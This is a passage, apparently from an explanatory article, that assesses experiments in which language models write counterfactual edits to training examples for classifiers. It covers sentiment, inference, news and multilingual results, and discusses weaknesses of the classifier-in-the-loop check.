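For reviews, the machine's edits were nearly as good as people's. A much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, did about as well on Amazon reviews, so there is little reason to pay people $0.65 for each edited review. For sentence pairs, human edits to the second sentence were far better, and the machine's edits gave results close to random guessing among three labels.

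The experiment does not show whether either kind of edit helps more than ordinary new examples, because adding edits enlarged the training set and no classifier was given the same number of unedited examples for comparison. The gains on reviews also seem too large to come from editing alone. When Kaushik and colleagues kept the training set the same size and replaced half the reviews with edits, BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews rose by about five points. Here, adding edits raised it by more than 13 points. On sentence pairs, the classifier trained without edits scored only 40.9% on data from its own source, so almost any additional data might have helped it.

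For news articles, the result can depend heavily on which model writes the edits and which test set is used. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote the edits, accuracy on BBC articles fell from 62.8% to between 42.5% and 48.6%, while accuracy on posts from online newsgroups rose from 41.1% to around 55% with most kinds of feedback. With Llama's edits, accuracy on the BBC articles ranged from 57.3% to 69.5%.

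### The classifier's mistakes

Unlike a human editor, the loop has the weakness of accepting an edit when a classifier changes its answer, whether or not the true label has changed. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the second sentence says that a girl is outside. The language model rewrote the first sentence to say that she was inside playing with a scooter, contradicting the second. The classifier labeled the pair neutral, so the system rejected this correct edit, and two rounds later it rejected nearly the same one. When the language model then wrote that the girl was riding the scooter indoors, the classifier labeled this as implying that she was outside.

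The opposite error, in which an edit changes the classifier's answer but not the review's sentiment, could do more damage. Suppose the classifier from the first section, which relies on Spielberg's name, checks edits to a favourable review. Replacing Spielberg with an unknown director might be enough to change its answer. The loop would stop there, and the team would add a favourable review with an unfavourable label to its training data, strengthening the shortcut it was trying to remove. Nobody has measured how often this happens with iFlip, but some of its edits seem to exploit the particular classifier used in the loop. In one test on news articles, 78% of the edits changed the answer of BERT, the classifier in the loop, but only 55% changed the answer of RoBERTa, a similar model outside it.

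### English edits and other languages

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, had three language models edit sentences in six languages for two tasks, inference on sentence pairs and sorting sentences into seven topics. In one experiment, they trained a multilingual version of BERT on English examples with and without English edits. The table gives its percentage accuracy in English. People wrote the edited test examples.

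| Model that wrote the edits | Topics, ordinary | Topics, edited | Inference, ordinary | Inference, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 | 68 | 68.7 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8 | 82 | 69.9 | 26 |
| Gemma3-27B | 85.9 | 86 | 71.7 | 34 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 83.8 | 82 | 70.9 | 34 |

On the human-edited tests, machine edits raised accuracy on topics by 14 to 18 points and lowered it on inference by 4 to 12. Every score is a multiple of two, which suggests that each test has only 50 examples and that a four-point loss amounts to two answers. The gain on topics is large enough to take more seriously, although edited tests favour models trained on edits.

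The tests in the other five languages resemble ordinary use more closely, and the inference tests are also larger. English edits lowered inference accuracy in 13 of 15 combinations of editor and language, even though they raised it in English every time. With Llama's edits, for example, accuracy fell from 60.1% to 55.0% in Arabic and from 56.1% to 51.3% in Hindi. Topic accuracy fell in 11 of the 15 combinations. The film-review experiments showed the reverse pattern, with edits slightly lowering accuracy on the original source and raising it by more on new ones.

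Some comparisons used different training settings with and without edits, which could account for part of the change. But training with and without Gemma's edits used the same settings, and inference accuracy still fell in all five languages. The training set with edits was up to twice as large, so the extra examples did not prevent the losses.

Poor edits are a likely cause. Only 43% to 51% of the English inference edits changed the targeted classifier's answer, compared with 87% to 92% of the topic edits. Some of the remaining inference edits added "not" without producing the intended label. Others were copies of the original sentence, which become mislabeled training examples when given a new label.

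When Wang and colleagues removed the copies and the edits in the wrong language, both of which a program can find, inference accuracy rose by 0.2 points in English and 1.2 in Spanish. They left in edits that contradict themselves and edits in which a "not" leaves the label unchanged, because a person has to read the sentence to recognize these, and checking them would have taken too long.
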